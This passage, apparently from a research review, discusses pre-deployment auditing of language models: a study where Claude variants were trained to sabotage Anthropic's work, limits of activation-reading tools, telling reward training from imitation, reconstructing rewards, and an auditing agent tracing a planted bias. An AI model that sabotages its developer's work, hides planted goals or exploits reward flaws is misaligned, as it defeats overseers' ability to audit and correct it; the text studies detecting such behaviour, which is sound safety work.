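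An audit can succeed without looking inside the model if the behaviour is obvious enough. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of other odd conversations.

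The models that committed sabotage had also learned by imitation. The researchers told a model in its system prompt to commit sabotage, deleted the prompt from the resulting conversations, and fine-tuned models on what was left. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to explain than accidental ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error that Google's Gemma made because a function's inputs had misleading names. They edited the prompts, sampled 30 replies to each version and recorded whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the effect of each edit, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations.

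None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Their output usually referred to both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never to a causal link between them. When an observer suspects that something in the context is responsible, editing it and sampling again is a more direct test and doesn't require the weights.

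### Telling reward training from imitation

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on narrow material, so a high success rate in them is weak evidence that the same methods can find the effects of reward training. The few studies that compare supervised fine-tuning with reward training suggest that the effects of reward training are harder to detect by looking inside the model.

Reward training can change a model's weights very little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured two models after 100 and 200 steps of reward training. No weight in either model had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its group. Small changes spread over billions of weights can still alter a model's behaviour, but an observer can't expect to find a few weights that obviously account for the change.

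Two runs of the same training also produce different weights, because details such as the order of the examples vary at random. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used this variation as a baseline for judging how much training changes a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to use software tools and measured how much its list of the 10,000 strongest links between features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations, changed. For each pair of models, the table gives the percentage of all listed links that appear on only one of the two lists.

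| Training | Two runs of the same training | Original and trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4–3.8 | 5.7–6.1 |
| Preference pairs (DPO), 29 steps | 3.0–3.3 | 3.2–3.6 |
| Reward training | 3.5–3.9 | 3.4–3.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model clearly further from the original than chance variation would, but reward training did not, even though it had improved the model's accuracy. The reward training was light and the model small, so heavier training might be easier to detect. Still, the absence of an internal trace doesn't show that no reward training took place.

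In the same study, a few features accounted for a large share of the links in both the original model and the reward-trained one. In the original model, the top 1% of features held 42.7% of the total strength. An observer who looked only at the reward-trained model could easily mistake this pattern, which came from pretraining, for an effect of the reward.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a more promising difference, found by adding vectors to pretrained models' activations at the right moments to turn them into reasoning models. This recovered about 76% of the improvement in mathematics for four models that had learned to reason through rewards, but far less for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. However, QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then rewards, gave results like those of the models trained by imitation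 alone. Commercial chatbots usually go through both stages in that order, so this difference may not reveal their reward stage.

If an observer already knows that a reward stage took place, and has the weights from before and after it, the formula from the section on reward training can help to reconstruct the reward. For two answers *y* and *y′* to the same prompt:

**r(c, y) − r(c, y′) = β × [log(p(y | c) / p₀(y | c)) − log(p(y′ | c) / p₀(y′ | c))]**

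The observer can calculate everything on the right except β. Suppose a flattering answer became twice as likely during training and a plain one half as likely. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39, so the reward favoured flattery. This number is a rough guide because real training only approximates the formula. *IR³* (2026) uses a related method to infer a reward from many pairs of replies by a reward-trained model and untrained baselines. It reports more than 90% precision in detecting replies that exploit flaws in the reward.

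The calculation can't show that the developer used a reward. Fine-tuning the model on flattering examples instead would also have made flattering answers more likely, and the formula would still return a preference for flattery.

Training data can help where replies and weights can't. In one run that Anthropic published from its auditing game, the agent noticed that the model kept recommending bottled water and other products, and by turn 30 the agent had attributed this to a commercial bias in the reward model. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found references to an invented study of such biases, and by turn 132 it attributed the habits to training on fictional research documents instead. The agent also found that system prompts could suppress the habits, and took this as proof that the model had learned them. But this doesn't show at which stage of training the model learned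 them, since a prompt can suppress a habit learned at any stage.

Without the data, the best substitute is a copy of the model from each stage. A habit that is rare after supervised fine-tuning and common after the reward stage came from something in the reward stage. If the developer used several rewards at once, though, the comparison may not show which one was responsible. Olmo 3's developers released such copies, which let Karouzos and colleagues trace most of the Think model's lost variety to imitation. Many developers publish only the pretrained and finished models, and outsiders don't have even those for GPT-4o. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished one shows only the combined effect of every fine-tuning stage.
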